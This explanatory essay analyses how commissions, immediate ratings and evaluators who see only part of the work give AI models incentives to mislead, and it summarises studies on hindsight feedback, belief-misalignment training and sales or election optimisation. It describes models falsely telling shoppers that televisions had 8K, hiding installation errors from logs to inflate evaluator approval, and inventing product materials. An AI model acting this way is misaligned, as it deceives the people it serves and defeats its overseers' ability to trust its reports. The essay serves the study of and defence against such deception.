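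A company will probably still want the assistant to sell things. If shoppers know the assistant's policy, full disclosure is its best policy when the weight w on the score is at least 2. If shoppers are credulous, the weight must be higher. Suppose buyers rate a product highly but it doesn't suit the shopper. Saying "this suits you" makes the shopper certain of something false and gives the assistant a reward of 1 − w. Saying "buyers rate this highly" leaves the shopper's belief that the product is suitable at 0.6 and gives a reward of 1 − 0.36w. Telling the whole truth gives 0. At a weight of 2, the lie is worse for the assistant than the whole truth, but the selective truth still gives 0.28. The weight has to be above about 2.8 before the whole truth gives a higher reward than both.

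### What the developer has to supply

The score depends on the developer knowing whether each product fits. If the developer's records are wrong about a product, the assistant scores higher by convincing shoppers of the error. Penalizing the assistant for refusing to answer would be easier, but it would encourage answers whether or not they were true.

The developer also has to measure the shopper's beliefs. Asking people is slow, and training may require many thousands of conversations, so a second language model might have to stand in for the shopper. The assistant could then learn phrases that change the second model's stated probability but wouldn't inform a person.

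Someone also has to choose the questions. If the developer asks shoppers only about ratings, an assistant can get a perfect score by accurately praising the ratings of products that don't suit them. We can list the main questions in advance for a shopping assistant, but we probably can't list everything people might need to know from a chatbot they ask about anything.

Finally, the receiver has to interpret the answer correctly. Suppose a shopper halves every probability the assistant states, and the assistant estimates a 40% chance that a product will fit. If it reports 40%, the shopper's belief is 0.2 and the expected score is −0.28. If it falsely reports 80%, the shopper's belief is 0.4 and the expected score is −0.24. The score rewards whatever produces the right belief, including a lie, so the developer would also need a rule against lying.

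The company could instead keep the commission but cancel it on any sale that an informed shopper would have refused. Recommending 3/7 of the bad products would then earn the assistant 0.3, the same as full disclosure. The assistant would have no reason to sell a bad product or to warn against it, so the company would have to add a small fine for each bad sale. This scheme doesn't require anyone to measure beliefs, but the developer still has to know which products fit, and it doesn't penalize lies that don't change a purchase.

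### Approval before the facts are known

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually rate a model's answers before they find out how the advice turned out. Suppose a shopper's rating equals the payoff they expect from their next action. A shopper who is certain that a product fits gives a 1, and one who decides to walk away gives a 0. The table shows the average ratings for credulous shoppers and for shoppers who know the policy.

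| Policy | Credulous shopper's rating | Credulous shopper's actual payoff | Rating and payoff of a shopper who knows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Recommend all good products and 3/7 of the bad ones | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommend everything | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |

The credulous shoppers' ratings are the same as the assistant's sales. Training on these ratings therefore gives the assistant the same incentive as a commission would, even if the company earns nothing from the sale. Each time the assistant recommends a bad product, it gets a rating of 1 from a shopper who would have given a 0 if they had known the facts.

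Shoppers who know the policy don't create this incentive, because their ratings match their payoffs on average. But a model's policy changes throughout training, and the people who rate its answers can't easily keep track of the changes.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

The problem extends to agents, which may do much of their work where nobody is watching. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gave an early mathematical treatment. In its model, an evaluator compares two runs of an agent but sees only part of what happened in each, such as what appears in a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and tends to prefer the run that seems better given that belief. The training method assumes the evaluator saw everything, so with enough comparisons it produces an agent whose work looks as good as possible to the evaluator.

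Let J be the true average value of an agent's work and J_obs the average value that the evaluator gives it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the work and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

If the agent's reward is the evaluator's estimate, the left side is the agent's average gain from the evaluator's ignorance, since an evaluator who saw everything would estimate the work at its true value.

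Lang and colleagues define two failures, both relative to the policy that is actually best. An agent shows deceptive inflation if it increases the evaluator's overestimates and so looks better. It shows overjustification if it reduces the evaluator's underestimates but does worse work as a result. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting proving how hard they worked last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

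Their main theorem concerns cases where the policy that looks best is different from the one that is really best. It assumes that the same events always produce the same log. The policy that looks best then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the one that is really best, so its J_obs − J is larger. By the equation above, it must have a larger E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a smaller E⁻, which is overjustification. The trained agent must therefore show at least one of them.

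Their examples use an agent that installs software. In one, it can hide error messages from the log. An evaluator who sees no message about a program might think the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the program. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough, the agent learns to hide its errors. In the other example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the evaluator dislikes long logs. If the evaluator is too suspicious of a missing message, the agent learns to print a long log to prove it did the work.

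Lang and colleagues also consider an evaluator who knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly. J_obs then equals J, as it does for the shopper who knows the policy, but they call this case unrealistic. A more practical remedy is a training method that accounts for what the evaluator couldn't see. In four small simulations, this method led to the best policy three times and ordinary training never did, though the researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck. The method can't always work, because some outcomes look identical to the evaluator. If a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, no number of comparisons will show which of the two the evaluator would prefer.

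### Feedback after the outcome

Another remedy is to ask people for feedback only after they know the result. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the result so that nobody has to make a bad purchase to provide the feedback. The setting is a marketplace like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, with three products and a shopper who has a particular requirement. In ordinary training, the shopper talks to the assistant, decides what to buy and then rates the conversation. In *RLHS*, a language model simulates what happens after the decision, so the shopper finds out whether the product meets the requirement before rating the assistant.

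The simulator can even be the model the developer is training. It predicts the outcome without seeing the conversation, so the assistant can't improve the simulated television by praising it. Simulation mistakes add error to the feedback, but they don't create an incentive to mislead.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B (2023) and Llama 3 8B (2024) on 10,000 comparisons for each task, with a larger model playing the shopper. True utility is 0 if the shopper buys nothing, −1 if the product they buy doesn't meet their requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the model told a shopper who wanted 8K resolution that two televisions had it when neither did. With ratings after the outcome, satisfaction and utility rose together, and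 the model said that none of the televisions had 8K.

They then had 200 people each shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B. Everyone rated the assistant before and after learning the outcome.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
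| Regret rate (purchases returned) | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings are a poor guide because, as the first row shows, people liked the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought.

Although the training covered only shopping, the benefit also carried over to other tasks. The model's average score on a set of tests for made-up facts rose from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

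A shopper who rates the assistant after the outcome is closer to a fully informed receiver, but still doesn't know everything. In the human study, people found out whether a product met their requirement only if they bought it. If training feedback worked this way, an assistant that kept quiet about a suitable product would not be penalized for it. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the simulated shopper gets all the hindsight information, which is closer to the regret test.

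The simulation also can't reveal a fault that is missing from the simulator's information, such as a kettle's tendency to catch fire. A company could use real outcomes instead, such as returns and complaints, but these may take years to arrive, and some buyers never discover what was wrong.

### Training against false beliefs

In their 2025 paper on deceptive dialogue, Abdulhai and colleagues come closer to a score on beliefs. Their main training example is a seller who wants a buyer to come and see a house. The house has several features, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). For each feature, they take the difference between this value and the buyer's belief, ignore the sign, and add up the differences to get the buyer's distance from the truth. Then

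belief misalignment = (distance after the conversation − distance before it) ÷ number of the seller's statements

The buyer is credulous, and a language model estimates their beliefs from the conversation. Twenty people rated how deceptive the seller was in 60 conversations sampled from four tasks. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for the share of false statements.

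The baseline is again the buyer's prior beliefs. A definition of deception that uses this baseline misses some cases of withholding, but the baseline works better in a reward. The buyer's starting distance is the same whatever the seller says, so subtracting it doesn't change which message is best, and the seller still gets a higher reward for mentioning a leaking roof.

Two other details of the measure could matter more in training. It divides by the number of statements, so a seller who has misled the buyer can reduce the measured harm by talking for longer. It also uses plain distance instead of squared error, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. This causes no problem in the experiment, where the seller knows every feature of the house, but a seller who was only 60% sure that the roof was sound would get the best expected result by making the buyer certain that it was.

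The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 9,700 pairs of dialogues, using several methods. The table shows some results for the house task, with belief misalignment rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before this training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned Llama 8B | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
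| Llama 8B after supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama 8B after reinforcement learning against belief misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper's headline result is a 77.6% reduction in deception, from 0.49 for the developer's separate instruction-tuned model to 0.11 for the model the researchers trained. Compared with the model they started from, the reduction is 74%. Both percentages depend on how they rescaled the measure, because the original can be negative.

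The most accurate seller was also less successful at the task, which isn't necessarily a flaw. In the shopping example, an assistant that moves from its best committed policy to full disclosure loses half its sales, but only those to people who shouldn't have bought the product. To judge the seller's loss, we would need to know how many of the lost visits were by buyers who would still have wanted to see the house if they had known the truth about it. Supervised training on filtered dialogues reduced misalignment less, but it didn't lower task reward.

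Ordinary instruction tuning seems to have reduced misalignment when the goal was accurate advice, but increased it when there was something to sell. On a task about nutrition advice, Llama 3.1 8B had a misalignment of 0.44 without instruction tuning and 0.13 with it. On the house task, the 70B model scored 0.20 without the tuning and 0.67 with it.

### Training to win customers and votes

A company could also train its model directly on what sells. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried this with two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 1,024 real products, a model wrote two sales pitches, and 20 simulated customers with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitch. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' reasons. They did the same with statements by election candidates and posts about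 news stories. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the pitches, statements and posts against the original product description, candidate biography or article.

The table shows how often the trained model beat the untrained one, and how often the checker found misrepresentation in sales pitches or disinformation in campaign statements.

| Task and model | Training | Win rate against untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
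|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Winners only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Winners and reasons | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | Winners only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales, Qwen | Winners and reasons | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | Winners only | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Llama | Winners and reasons | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | Winners only | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
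| Elections, Qwen | Winners and reasons | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The 14.0% rise is relative. The share of pitches flagged as deceptive rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about one more pitch in every 300. The effect on news posts was larger but less consistent. With the second kind of training, disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% in Qwen's posts but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% in Llama's.

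In sales, Llama's win rate rose by about 6 percentage points, but at most 0.3% more of its pitches contained misrepresentation that the checker could find. Even if all those extra pitches had won, they would account for only a small part of the improvement. The rest might come from better writing, which would be harmless, or from choosing favorable facts more carefully, which a check for misrepresentation could miss.

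We could find out by showing customers the full product description after they choose and letting them choose again. If the trained model's advantage came from clearer writing, informed customers should still prefer its pitches, or at least not regret their choice. If it came from selecting which facts to mention, many would change their minds. El and Zou tested the training on people as well as simulated customers. People preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), but they too were choosing the pitch that would make them more likely to buy, so the result doesn't show whether they would be glad they had bought.

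In one example, the untrained model didn't mention what a watch case was made of in its pitch. After the first kind of training, the model mentioned "high-quality materials," and after the second, it said the case was silicone, which wasn't in the product description. The models made these claims despite being instructed to stay truthful.

### The developers' written rules

Training that rewards good results doesn't distinguish between honest advice and a helpful lie that leads a shopper to the same correct belief. Written rules can prohibit the lie. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, including being helpful and honest and avoiding deceptive actions. Anthropic says the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior.

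A rule against deceptive actions covers more than false statements, though the definitions compared earlier differ on when silence is deceptive. Anthropic also wants Claude to be exceptionally helpful. An assistant isn't being very helpful if it knows a product would suit the shopper and never mentions it, whether or not it deceives anyone.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Its October 2026 version, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five underlying values. One is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that truthfully praised a product's ratings could still fall short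 of this value by leaving the shopper less able to make a good choice.

One passage in the Model Spec resembles the full-information counterfactual. The passage, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval." It also says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to consequences they have overlooked, which is close to the regret test.

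But the Model Spec also says that a model shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. It should raise the relevant considerations and let the user think about them. So if a shopper is about to buy a product that doesn't fit, the assistant should tell them, not quietly cancel the order or invent a reason not to buy. This restriction would also apply to a medical chatbot that hid a patient's odds because it expected the patient to be grateful later. A reward for low regret or accurate beliefs doesn't include this restriction, so a developer would have to add it.

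These rules allow some withholding. Mowshowitz reports that the model should use what it knows about a user without giving away private information. Newsroom America adds that acting with care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Those norms usually let a seller keep its lowest acceptable price secret. A harder case is a store that tells its assistant not to discuss whether products fit. OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models direct them within limits it sets, so the answer depends on whether those limits allow silence about something so important to the shopper. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases.

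Publishing the rules gives users some idea of a model's policy, but not enough for the policy-disclosure test, because a shopper can't learn how often the assistant recommends bad products from a statement of what the company wants. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution and says it will be open about the differences, for example in the reports it publishes on its models.

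If a company prohibits deception but rewards its model for sales or immediate ratings, the model may still learn to leave out bad news, as the shopping and sales experiments suggest. The company could reduce this risk by giving its graders the same private information as the model, so that they can mark down an answer that praises a product's ratings but omits the fact that the product doesn't fit.
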